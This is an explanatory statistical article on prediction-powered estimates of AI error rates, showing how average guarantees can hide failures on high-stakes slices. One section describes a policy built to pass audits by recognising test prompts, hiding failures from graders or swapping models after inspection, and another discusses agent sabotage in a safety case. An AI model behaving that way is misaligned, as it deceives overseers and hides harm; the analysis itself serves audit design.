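# Average and subgroup validity of prediction-powered error estimates

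## What a prediction-powered interval says about an error rate

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method for estimating a quantity, such as the share of an AI system's answers that contain an error. It combines a large set of outputs that a program has graded with a small random sample of outputs that people have also labelled. The labelled sample, or human audit, shows how far off the automatic grades are on average, and the method corrects for the difference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with examples such as protein science, astronomy and the monitoring of deforestation. Evaluators of language models have since adopted it because they face the same shortage of trusted measurements.

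The method gives a confidence interval for the average error rate over all the prompts the system receives. A company or regulator often wants a narrower rate, such as the error rate on medical questions or on the requests where a mistake does the most harm. Whether a valid interval supports any claim about those narrower rates depends on exactly what its guarantee covers.

### Why evaluators combine two kinds of grades

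Human labels are accurate but slow and expensive to collect. According to *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024), the cost becomes a burden at a few hundred labels. A sample of that size leaves a wide interval when errors are rare. An automatic grader (also called an autorater, or an LLM judge when a language model does the grading) can score every output, but its scores may be systematically too high or too low. The paper adds that this bias can get much worse when developers tune a model to raise its automatic scores.

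Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the bias as a formula. Applied to errors, it is:

share flagged = (error rate × sensitivity) + (1 − error rate) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that it does not flag. The share of outputs flagged equals the error rate only if the grader is perfect or its misses and false flags cancel out. Real graders are far from perfect. Fiedler cites a 2025 benchmark on which the accuracy of language-model judges ranged from near chance to around 80%.

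More automatic grades do not fix the problem, since they only narrow the interval around the wrong number. GLIDE's *Standard annotation budget*, a tutorial for a Python library, shows this on one simulated dataset in which 10% of conversations contain a fabrication. The 2,200 automatic grades alone give an interval of 4.6% to 6.5%, which excludes the true rate. The 200 human labels alone give 3.8% to 11.2%, and the two sources combined give 5.4% to 11.1%.

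### The estimator and a worked example

Write Y = 1 when a human finds an error in a conversation and Y = 0 otherwise, and f = 1 when the automatic grader flags it. With N graded conversations and n audited ones, the estimate is the automatic average plus a correction that Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier:

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i}_{\text{automatic average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - f_j)}_{\text{rectifier}}$$

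The rectifier is the average difference between human label and automatic grade in the audit. Both terms carry sampling error, and the 95% interval adds their variances:

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{s^2_{f}}{N}}$$

Suppose a company runs a grader over 100,000 conversations and the grader flags 2% of them as errors. The company then draws 500 of the conversations at random for a human audit. The auditors find 15 errors. The grader had flagged 10 of these and missed 5, and it had made no false flags in the sample. The rectifier is 5/500, or 1.0%, so the estimated error rate is 2.0% + 1.0% = 3.0%.

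The difference Y − f equals 1 in five audited conversations and 0 in the other 495, so its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The variance of the grades is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The standard error of the prediction-powered estimate is √(0.0099/500 + 0.0196/100,000), or about 0.45 percentage points, which gives an interval of about 2.1% to 3.9%. The audit alone also gives an estimate of 3.0%, but its standard error is 0.76 points and its interval is 1.5% to 4.5%. The company would need roughly 1,450 human labels to match the narrower interval without using the grades.

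The two point estimates agree here because the audit happened to contain flagged conversations at exactly the overall rate of 2%. If it had contained 13 flagged conversations, all of them real errors, and the same five missed errors, the human labels alone would have given 3.6%, while the PPI estimate would have stayed at 3.0%. PPI takes the share of flagged conversations from the large set, so the audit has to estimate only what the grader gets wrong, which varies less from sample to sample.

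Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit. The 100,000 grades contribute about 1% of the variance, so using only 10,000 would widen the interval from ±0.88 to ±0.91 points. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found a similarly small benefit from extra automatic labels on search data. With 30 human-labelled queries, adding 60,000 automatically judged queries cut the standard error of a ranking score from 4.45 to 3.50, and adding 3,000 reduced it almost as much.

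Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that sets how much the estimate relies on the grader:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{audit}}), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the average of the human labels. Users estimate λ*, the value that minimises the variance, from the data. In the example it is about 0.98, so the interval is almost the same as with plain PPI. The gain depends on how well the grades track the human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the fraction of labels saved is about R², the share of the variation in the human labels that the grades explain. In the example R² is 0.66, which is consistent with 500 labels plus grades giving about the same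 precision as 1,450 labels alone.

### Why the grader need not be accurate

In a random audit, the average grade has the same expected value as the average grade over all conversations, so the expected value of the estimate is E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y], the true error rate. The E[f] terms cancel however accurate the grader is. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (Lee and Kim, 2026) proves the general version for an audit drawn at random without replacement, and concludes that a wrong predictor makes the estimate less precise but not invalid. The idea is older than machine learning, and survey statisticians call the formula the difference estimator.

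A grader that never flags anything has an automatic average of zero and a rectifier of 15/500, so PPI returns the same estimate and interval as the human labels alone. A grader that flags 20% of conversations at random also leaves the estimate unbiased, but its noise widens the interval to about ±3.8 points, compared with ±1.5 from the labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) reports that when labels are scarce, PPI improves on the labels alone only if Var(f) is smaller than 2 Cov(Y, f). PPI++ limits the harm from a poor grader by moving λ towards zero, and in large samples its interval is never wider than the one from human labels. The protection is weaker in small samples because the user has to estimate λ from the same few labels. For normally distributed data, the paper reports that PPI++ helps only if the correlation between grade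 and label exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.04 for 500 labels and 0.24 for 20.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes another correction, a bias-corrected estimator with its own intervals. Fiedler examines the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction from epidemiology that divides by Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) and becomes unstable when the grader is weak. In Fiedler's simulated comparisons of two models, PPI++ intervals stayed close to their stated coverage over the whole range of grader quality.

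### What the interval assumes

The guarantee holds however inaccurate the grader is, but only if the audit meets several conditions. The audited conversations must be a random sample of the conversations the interval is about. If the company audits only conversations that users complained about, the grader's errors there may differ from its errors elsewhere, and the rectifier would then correct by the wrong amount. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of having a label depends on the unobserved outcome, every method they tried was biased, including the plain average of the labels. The evaluator can still sample some conversations at higher rates than others if they know the sampling probabilities and weight by them, as in stratified sampling, which draws separately from fixed slices.

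The formula also assumes that the human labels are correct. If the auditors overlook one error in five, the interval centres on about four fifths of the true error rate, and nothing in the data shows that it is too low.

A third condition is that nobody has fitted the grader to the audited conversations. If developers train it on those labels, or rewrite its instructions until it agrees with them, it will agree better on the 500 audited conversations than on the rest. The differences will then look smaller than they are, and the interval will be too narrow. Song and colleagues call this practice double-dipping, and on house-price data it pushed coverage below the stated level. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a remedy for evaluators who must use one set of labels for both purposes. They train the grader on part of the labelled data and compute the differences only on the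 part left out, rotating the parts until every label has been used to compute a difference.

The policy, meaning the AI system under evaluation viewed as a rule from prompts to outputs, must also stay the same. A rectifier measured on one model's outputs may be wrong for another's. In Fiedler's case study on biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.09 on one small open model's answers and 0.38 on another's. A company that updates its model therefore needs a new audit.

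The last assumption is most likely to fail for a system that rarely errs. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes the estimate well only when the audit contains enough disagreements between humans and grader. The interval in the example depends on just five missed errors among 500 labels. An exact binomial interval for 5 in 500 runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If false flags never occur, that puts the error rate between 2.3% and 4.3%, so the normal formula's upper limit was somewhat too low.

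The problem is worse when the audit finds no missed errors. The rectifier and its estimated variance are then both zero, and the formula gives 2.0% ± 0.1. But if the grader misses errors in 0.3% of conversations, a random audit of 500 will include none of them about 22% of the time. The interval then excludes the true rate of 2.3%, so its actual coverage is at most about 78%.

Simulations are consistent with this. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reports close to nominal coverage for a mean over 2,500 repetitions at a sample size of 1,000. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tests a variant that recalibrates the grader on the labeled data. With 20 labels and a yes-or-no outcome, that variant's intervals covered the truth in only 81% to 87% of runs. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which studies methods that adaptively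 choose what to label, reports severe undercoverage for rare events on one dataset. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give intervals that do not need the normal approximation. These are safer for audits with a handful of errors, though usually wider.

### The average and the confidence level

In the estimate "3.0%, with a 95% interval of 2.1% to 3.9%", the interval describes uncertainty about a single number, the error rate averaged over all prompts, with each conversation counting equally. Readers often mistake it for the range of error rates across topics, but a topic could have an error rate of 20% without contradicting the interval.

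The 95% means that if the company drew a fresh random sample of 500 conversations many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the average error rate. It does not mean that the system is reliable on 95% of prompts. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on about 1.36 million galaxy images that already had human labels. They hid most of the labels, drew a new labelled sample 100 times, and checked the intervals against the known share of spiral galaxies. A larger audit would generally narrow the interval, and a higher confidence level would make intervals contain the average more often, but the result would still describe only the average error rate.

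"Valid" could refer to any of four different guarantees for the company's data. Suppose the company sorts the conversations into ten topics, and medical questions make up 4% of all prompts.

| Guarantee | What must hold in at least 95% of repeated audits |
|---|---|
| Marginal validity | The interval contains the error rate over all conversations. |
| Subgroup validity | An interval built for medical questions contains the error rate on medical questions. |
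| Simultaneous validity | The intervals for all ten topics contain their own topics' error rates in the same audit. |
| Conditional validity | For any single prompt, the interval for that prompt contains the policy's probability of failing on it. |

The interval of 2.1% to 3.9% has only marginal validity, meaning that its guarantee applies to the average error rate over all prompts. The guarantee holds whether a policy's errors are spread evenly across topics or concentrated on high-stakes prompts.

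For subgroup validity, the company can apply the same formula to the medical conversations alone, since a random audit of all conversations is also random among the medical ones. But only about 20 of the 500 labels fall in that slice. A single missed error among them raises the slice's estimated error rate by five percentage points and widens the interval to almost ±10 points. The normal approximation is also doubtful with so few labels.

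Simultaneous validity, which means that all the intervals are correct at once, requires even wider intervals. Ten separate 95% intervals, if their errors are independent, are all correct in only about 60% of audits. The usual correction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues include in PPI++ for estimates with several components, is to split the permitted 5% error among the intervals. With ten topics, each interval needs 99.5% coverage, so the factor 1.96 becomes 2.81 and every interval grows by 43%.

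Conditional validity concerns the policy's failure rate on a given prompt, which the audit does not measure. A given prompt may appear only once among the 100,000 conversations and will probably not be in the audit. Even if it is, one human label shows whether the policy failed that time, which is little evidence of how often it would fail on the same prompt again. The rectifier cannot provide this rate, because it averages the grader's mistakes over 500 different conversations.

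## How a low average can hide failure on high-stakes cases

Suppose that 1% of the prompts in the company's data, or 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations, are high-stakes, such as questions about drug doses where a wrong answer could injure someone. These prompts form a slice, which is a subset of prompts with a common feature. In the audit of 500 conversations, the estimated average error rate was 3.0%, with an interval of 2.1% to 3.9%. That result is compatible with a policy that handles the high-stakes prompts as well as any others, and with one that fails on all of them.

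### Two policies with the same audit result

Policy A fails on 3% of prompts of every kind, and the grader catches two thirds of its failures on each kind. Policy B fails on all high-stakes prompts, which make up 1% of the total, and on 2.02% of the others. The grader catches all of B's failures on ordinary prompts and none on high-stakes prompts. B's average error rate is 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 2.02%, or 3.0%, the same as A's.

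| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on high-stakes prompts | 3% | 100% |
| Error rate on other prompts | 3% | 2.02% |
| Average error rate | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Errors the grader flags, expected in 500 audited conversations | 10 | 10 |
| Errors the grader misses, expected in 500 | 5 | 5 |
| Correct outputs, expected in 500 | 485 | 485 |

Both columns lead to the same estimate, 2.0% + 1.0% = 3.0%, and to the same interval. Under either policy, a randomly drawn conversation has a 2% chance of being a flagged error, a 1% chance of being a missed error, and a 97% chance of being correct and unflagged. Any set of human labels and automatic grades is therefore as likely under A as under B. PPI uses only these labels and grades, so neither it nor any other formula limited to them can distinguish the policies, however many conversations the company audits.

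The audit records may still contain enough information to tell A from B. About five of the 500 audited conversations will be high-stakes, and under B all of them are failures. Under A, the probability that all five would fail is about 1 in 40 million. An auditor who had marked the high-stakes conversations beforehand would almost certainly notice the failures, since only 0.7% of random 500-conversation audits would include no high-stakes conversations. The company loses this information when it reduces the audit to one average, and never has it if nobody marks the high-stakes conversations.

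### How much error a slice can contain

Write e for the average error rate, p for the mass of a slice (its share of all prompts), and r for an error rate within one part of the data. The average is a weighted sum:

$$e = p\,r_{\text{slice}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{rest}} \;\ge\; p\,r_{\text{slice}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_{\text{slice}} \le \min\left(1, \frac{e}{p}\right)$$

The average alone gives no tighter bound, because a policy that fails at rate e/p inside the slice and never outside it reaches the limit. If the slice's share of prompts is smaller than the average error rate, a policy can fail on every prompt in the slice and also on some prompts outside it, as B does.

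| Mass of the slice | Highest possible error rate if the average is 3.0% | If the average is 3.9%, the interval's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 7.8% |
| 30% | 10% | 13% |
| 10% | 30% | 39% |
| 4% (medical questions) | 75% | 97.5% |
| 1% (high-stakes prompts) | 100% | 100% |

Whenever the interval's upper limit is above the true average, all the figures in the right-hand column are correct at once for every slice of the given size, including slices nobody has named. The company therefore needs no extra correction for looking at many slices, but the limits are useful only for slices that make up a large part of the data.

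The company might try to make the average error rate low enough to rule out high error rates in small slices too. To show that no slice containing 1% of outputs has an error rate of 1% or more, it would need an average below 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. That is 1/300 of the average for A or B. If an audit of n outputs finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so the company would need about 30,000 human-labeled outputs with no errors. One error would raise the requirement to about 47,000. Automatic grades hardly reduce these numbers, since the audit must still show that the grader misses fewer than one error per 10,000 outputs. For a slice the company can identify, about 300 human-labeled outputs from that slice with no errors would support the same claim.

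Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) generalize the bound in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. They look for the highest average loss among all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the data. An evaluator first chooses the attributes that may define a subpopulation, such as age or topic. The worst case is then the average error rate over the α share of the data whose attributes go with the highest error rates. In finance, this quantity is called conditional value-at-risk.

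If the attribute is whether a prompt is high-stakes, the worst-case error rate for policy A is 3% at every α. For policy B it is 100% at α = 1%. At α = 5% it falls to 21.6%, compared with a ceiling e/α of 60%, because the worst subpopulation then includes four ordinary prompts for every high-stakes one. How close a policy comes to the ceiling set by its average error rate depends on how well the chosen attributes predict its failures.

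If slices can be defined by the failures themselves, every policy that makes errors has a slice with a 100% error rate. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) points out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of unfairness to the group of people it misclassified. The roughly 3,000 conversations on which policy A failed also form a set with a 100% error rate, but this is no evidence against A. A slice is informative only if its definition does not depend on the errors. B is worse than A because anyone could have identified the high-stakes prompts before seeing any outputs.

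Separate rates for a few broad slices may also hide the problem, because each rate is itself an average. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a classifier that approves only black men and white women, all of them, in an evenly mixed population. It approves 50% of each race and 50% of each sex, but no black women. Their fairness criterion multiplies a group's deviation from the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and caps the product. They argue that some allowance for small groups is unavoidable when estimating from a finite sample. If the criterion is applied to error rates, the product for B's high-stakes slice is 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0097, so B would satisfy a cap of 0.01 while failing on every case in the slice.

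### Severity and the worst placement of errors

An error rate counts each failure once, whatever its consequences. Let severity, s, be the cost of a failure on a given prompt, and suppose it is 100 in the high-stakes slice and 1 elsewhere. The expected cost per prompt is:

- Policy A: 0.01 × 0.03 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.03 × 1 = 0.06
- Policy B: 0.01 × 1 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.0202 × 1 = 1.02

B costs 17 times as much as A at the same error rate. The severities are invented, but the reason for the gap is general. With Y = 1 for a failure,

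$$E[sY] = E[s]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(s,Y)$$

PPI estimates E[Y], the average error rate. If the company knows how severe a failure would be on each prompt, it also knows the average severity, E[s], which is 1.99 here. The covariance between severity and failure measures whether failures tend to fall on severe cases, and it can't be computed from the average error rate. For A the covariance is zero, so the cost is 1.99 × 0.03. For B the covariance adds 0.96 to the cost.

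No policy with a 3% average error rate can cost more than B. Take any policy that fails on some ordinary prompts while succeeding on some high-stakes ones. Moving one failure from an ordinary prompt to a high-stakes prompt leaves the average unchanged and adds 99 to the total cost. The cost keeps rising with such moves until the policy fails on the whole slice, and the remaining failures, equal to 2% of all prompts, then have to fall on ordinary prompts. With several levels of severity, the costliest arrangement fills the most severe level first, then the next. The maximum is:

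$$\max E[sY] = e \times (\text{average severity of the most severe share } e \text{ of prompts})$$

This is the tail average of Li and colleagues, applied to severity instead of error rates. If every failure falls in the most severe 3% of prompts, the average severity of a failure is (100 + 1 + 1)/3 = 34, and the expected loss is 0.03 × 34 = 1.02. If no failure falls on a prompt with severity 100, the expected loss is 0.03. An average error rate of 3% is therefore compatible with any expected loss from 0.03 to 1.02.

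Reducing the average error rate barely lowers the maximum cost as long as there are still enough errors to fill the high-stakes slice. If the error rate falls by half, to 1.5%, the maximum cost falls only from 1.02 to 1.005. A policy that failed on 1% of prompts, all of them high-stakes, would have a third of A's error rate but a cost of 1.00, about 17 times A's. A company that chose between the two by average error would choose the more harmful one.

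If the company can assign severities in advance, it can estimate the expected cost directly by applying PPI to sY and sf in place of Y and f. The resulting interval is marginally valid for the average cost, but it is wide. For B, a typical audit of 500 gives about 1.02 ± 0.87, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from how many high-stakes conversations the sample includes. For A, about 95% of audits would contain no high-stakes failure that the grader missed, so the normal approximation would be unreliable.

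### Why the overall correction fails on a slice

The company has automatic grades for all 1,000 high-stakes conversations, so it may try to estimate the slice's error rate without further labels by adding the rectifier from the whole audit to the slice's automatic average. For policy A this gives the right answer, 2% + 1% = 3%. For policy B the grader flags nothing in the slice, so the estimate is 0% + 1% = 1%, while the true rate is 100%.

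Write δ for the average of Y − f over all conversations and δ_slice for the same average within the slice. The expected value of the estimate is:

$$E[\hat r_{\text{slice}}] = r_{\text{slice}} - (\delta_{\text{slice}} - \delta)$$

For B, δ_slice is 100 percentage points and δ is 1 point, so the estimate is 99 points too low. The usual formula would give an interval of about 0.1% to 1.9%. With 50,000 labels instead of 500, the interval would shrink to 0.9% to 1.1%, but the estimate would still be 99 points too low. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) derives the same kind of bias for experiments that compare treated and untreated groups, and shows that it does not depend on the number of labels.

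On B's ordinary prompts, the overall rectifier errs in the other direction, raising a correct automatic average of 2.02% to an estimate of 3.02%. Weighted by each slice's share of the population, the two biases are 0.01 × (−99) and 0.99 × (+1) points. These cancel, so the estimate for the whole population can be right while both slice estimates are wrong.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, observed a milder form of this on real data. They used a fine-tuned language model to simulate answers to a US dietary survey, estimated one overall correction from 100 human responses, and shifted all the simulated answers so that their average matched the corrected one. They then compared seven subgroups with the actual survey. The error in mean daily energy intake fell in six subgroups, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but rose from 4.6%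 to 7.3% for women. They warn that a correction from sparse labels can follow majority patterns and leave minorities with wrong estimates. Women slightly outnumbered men in this survey, so an overall correction can also worsen estimates for a group that is not small.

Mozer's remedy is to apply the formula separately within each group, as the company could for medical questions. This removes the bias but leaves few labels per group. Survey statisticians faced the same trade-off when they estimated rates for small districts from national surveys. Their "synthetic" estimator applies a relationship fitted on the whole sample to each district. According to *Small Area Estimation of Health Outcomes* (2020), its variance shrinks as the total sample grows, but correcting its bias with a district's own data makes the variance depend on that district's sample size. The high-stakes slice has about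 five of the 500 labels, so its standard error would be about ten times that of the full sample if grader errors had the same spread in both.

Statisticians often compromise by taking a weighted average of the biased, precise estimate and the unbiased, imprecise one. The best weights depend on the size of the bias. *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation* (2013) notes that statisticians usually can't assess the bias for a particular area accurately enough.

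### A policy designed to pass the audit

Policy B could arise by accident, for example from training data with few high-stakes examples. An adversary who wanted to do the most harm without exceeding a 3% average error rate would also build this policy. The adversary could know the sample size, the formula and the types of error that the grader overlooks.

Random auditing still gives an unbiased estimate of the average against this adversary. In the survey-sampling view that Mozer describes, the outcomes are fixed and only the choice of which ones to label is random, so the proof that PPI is unbiased does not depend on why the policy fails where it does. If the 100,000 outputs exist before the draw, each failure has the same 1-in-200 chance of entering the audit, whether accidental or deliberate.

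The interval is more vulnerable than the estimate. An adversary could keep the failures that the grader misses so rare that many audits contain none. The company would therefore need an interval that does not rely on the normal approximation.

Marginal validity also requires that the policy cannot distinguish audited cases from others. This is easy to ensure when auditors sample from logs of past conversations, and harder when they send new test prompts. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) models an audit in which a platform receives all the test queries at once and can recognise them, and notes that this makes manipulation easier. Suppose policy B recognised the five high-stakes prompts in an audit and answered them correctly. The auditors would find ten errors, all of which the grader had flagged. The rectifier would be zero and the interval would be 2.0% ± 0.1, although the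 true average would still be 3%.

Fairness audits are similarly fragile. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates that with 400 test queries, split evenly between two groups, a provider can hide a one-point excess disparity by changing two answers. It discusses defending against this with "canaries", queries whose answers the auditor already knows from another source. If 50 of the 500 audited prompts were canaries and the policy altered five answers without knowing which prompts were canaries, there would be about a 41% chance that it altered at least one canary answer. The paper proposes a protocol that prevents the provider from tailoring its answers to the audit set.

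A company can also change the policy after the audit. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a company that presents one model for inspection and then deploys another that matches it only on the inspected samples. Choosing better test queries may not help, because the paper cites an earlier proof that, for sufficiently flexible classes of models, no strategy that only queries the model from outside can do better than uniform random sampling. To apply the audit result to next month's outputs, the company would need evidence that the same policy is still running.

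An adversary may also exploit the scoring rule. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) considers an auditor who publishes the rule and the pass threshold, and a platform that then picks the content that benefits it most while still passing. For example, the platform can reword or relabel harmful items so that they score better but remain just as harmful. PPI can correct for this if the rewording deceives only the automatic grader, but not if it also deceives the human auditors. If the published rule is "average error below 4%", policy B passes without any such manipulation.

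### When the average is enough

Expected harm per prompt is at most the highest severity times the average error rate. If the highest severity is 1, a 3% error rate limits expected harm to 0.03 per prompt, whichever prompts the failures occur on. An average is therefore adequate evidence of safety when no single failure matters much.

Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* (2021) develops this idea for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. Those periods must be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system. When the inputs change, the system may perform badly until it is retrained on the new cases, but if each decision matters little, the total harm during that period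 is small.

Christiano states the goal formally. Let ρ be the largest difference in value that one decision can make, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is a total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, of order

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

The loss per decision then shrinks as T grows. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Online learning has a standard bound of this kind for convex problems, where training cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano offers a heuristic argument for that case.

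The comparison between policies A and B depends heavily on ρk. Suppose the company retrains after every 10,000 conversations. If every failure had severity 1, the total severity before the next retraining would be about 300 under either policy. If failures in the slice had severity 100 instead, the total would be about 600 under A and 10,200 under B. And if one high-stakes failure did irreversible harm, even A would be unacceptable, because it has a 95% chance of at least one such failure in 10,000 conversations.

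Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build a safety argument on a low-stakes setting. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical AI agent that does AI research inside a company. Its developers train it through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge that simulates human judgement decides the winner. The sketch needs four claims:

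1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim must account for where errors occur, and Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that each error does as much harm as it could. They rely on limits to what the agent can do. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It sends out something like a research paper, which is checked further before anyone uses it, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The setting is low-stakes if successful sabotage takes at least Z bad actions within one run and the error rate makes that many very unlikely.

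A low average error rate can also hide errors concentrated in some runs. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 1%, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The expected number of errors per run is 10, and if errors are independent, 50 in one run is practically impossible. But if ε is only an average over many runs, the agent could make 50 errors in 20% of runs and none in the others. The e/p bound applies here too, with runs in place of slices. The argument therefore requires a limit on errors within each run, or evidence that errors do not cluster in particular runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that copies of the agent might coordinate across runs despite the resets.

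They also say that the argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can do great harm. The fourth claim is then false by definition, and the third fails because retraining comes too late. They think the low-stakes assumption probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. Among other things, they hope that the human errors that let mistakes through in training become rarer as the mistakes become more severe, so that the remaining failures are inconsequential. In the cost formula above, this would make the covariance between severity and failure negative. They call this plausible, but an average error rate cannot show whether it is true. Overall, they judge that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

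A setting can also stop being low-stakes. According to the sketch, continued training may make the agent more capable, so that sabotage takes fewer bad actions than the developers assumed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for alignment more broadly, arguing that they mostly justify a system after its development, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to consider hazards throughout a system's life.

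Christiano warns that even when every decision is low-stakes, thousands of small changes that people do not understand can make a situation worse. Adding up the severity of each failure would understate this harm. A human audit might miss it entirely, because auditors can label only the failures they recognise.

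## Impossibility theorems: why no method can guarantee every case

Since an average can hide a slice that fails completely, an evaluator might want a guarantee for every prompt, or at least for every slice above some size. Statisticians have studied this problem most closely for conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers for each new case. They have proved that without assumptions about the data, any method with such a guarantee must give answers too vague to be useful.

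### Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

In the most common version, split conformal prediction, the user fits a model on part of the labelled data and measures the size of its errors on n held-out cases. The user then takes q, the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of these errors, and reports "prediction ± q" for each new case. If the held-out cases and the new case are random draws from the same population, the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors. The reported range therefore contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. This property, called coverage, holds for any distribution and any model, however poor.

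This guarantee, like the prediction-powered interval's, is an average over cases. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) describe a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) measured a milder imbalance on a standard collection of 4,601 emails. With the permitted error set at 5%, the prediction sets missed the correct label for 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam, averaged over eight random splits of the data.

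### A guarantee at every input

The strongest version of the guarantee, conditional coverage, is

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every distribution and almost every input } x$$

Vovk's theorem concerns inputs that have zero probability individually, as when inputs are continuous measurements and no exact value ever recurs. If a method has conditional coverage, then for every distribution and almost every such input:

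- when the answer is a number, the set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α;
- when the answer is one of several labels, each label, right or wrong, is in the set with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose the label is whether a policy failed, and α is 5%. The set must then include "failed" at least 95% of the time and "did not fail" at least 95% of the time, so it contains at least 1.9 labels on average. A method that ignores the data can achieve the same 1.9 average by returning both labels 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

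Vovk adapted the proof from a lemma in Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). It starts by assuming that a method leaves out the label "failed" too often in some region of inputs. The proof shrinks the region until a training sample will almost certainly contain no case from it, then changes the distribution so that the policy always fails there. The training data look almost the same, so the method still leaves out "failed" about as often. But "failed" is now the correct label throughout the region, so the method breaks its guarantee. For numerical answers, the proof instead spreads the answers in the region over a range too wide for any finite set to cover.

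The region can shrink in this way only if no single input in it has positive probability. If an input recurs, a method can rely on just the past cases with that same input, and with enough of them it can give a narrow set.

### Every group above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues examined a weaker requirement, that coverage be at least 1 − α within every group of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the population. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, for example, the prediction sets must contain the true value at least 90% of the time in any group that makes up at least 1% of the population.

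Ordinary conformal prediction achieves this if the user sets the permitted error to α × δ, which here is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 99.9% coverage on average. Even if all the misses fall in one group containing 1% of cases, that group's miss rate is at most 0.1%/1% = 10%. This is the e/p bound, with misses in place of policy errors. Running the method at 90% coverage would guarantee nothing for a group of that size, because the bound would be 0.1/0.01 = 10, and a miss rate can't exceed 1.

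The stricter level requires wider ranges and more labels. If answers are normally distributed around an accurate model's predictions with the same spread everywhere, a 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide and a 99.9% range is 6.58, about twice as wide. A finite range at 99.9% also requires at least 999 held-out cases. With the 500 labels in the company's audit, the method would need the 501st smallest error, since ⌈0.999 × 501⌉ = 501, but there are only 500 errors.

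One might expect a cleverer method to do better, but Barber and colleagues proved that hardly any improvement is possible. Let L(1 − a) be the shortest average length that ranges with 1 − a average coverage could have if one knew the distribution. For every distribution in which no input recurs, any method that meets the group requirement has

$$E[\text{length}] \;\ge\; \inf_{0\le c\le 1}\; \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\; L(1-c\alpha\delta)$$

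Setting c = 1 gives the simple method. Smaller values of c correspond to an even stricter level, with an empty set returned in a random fraction of cases. In the normal example, the smallest value is about 6.56 standard deviations, at c close to 0.75, so no method can improve on 6.58 by more than about 0.3%.

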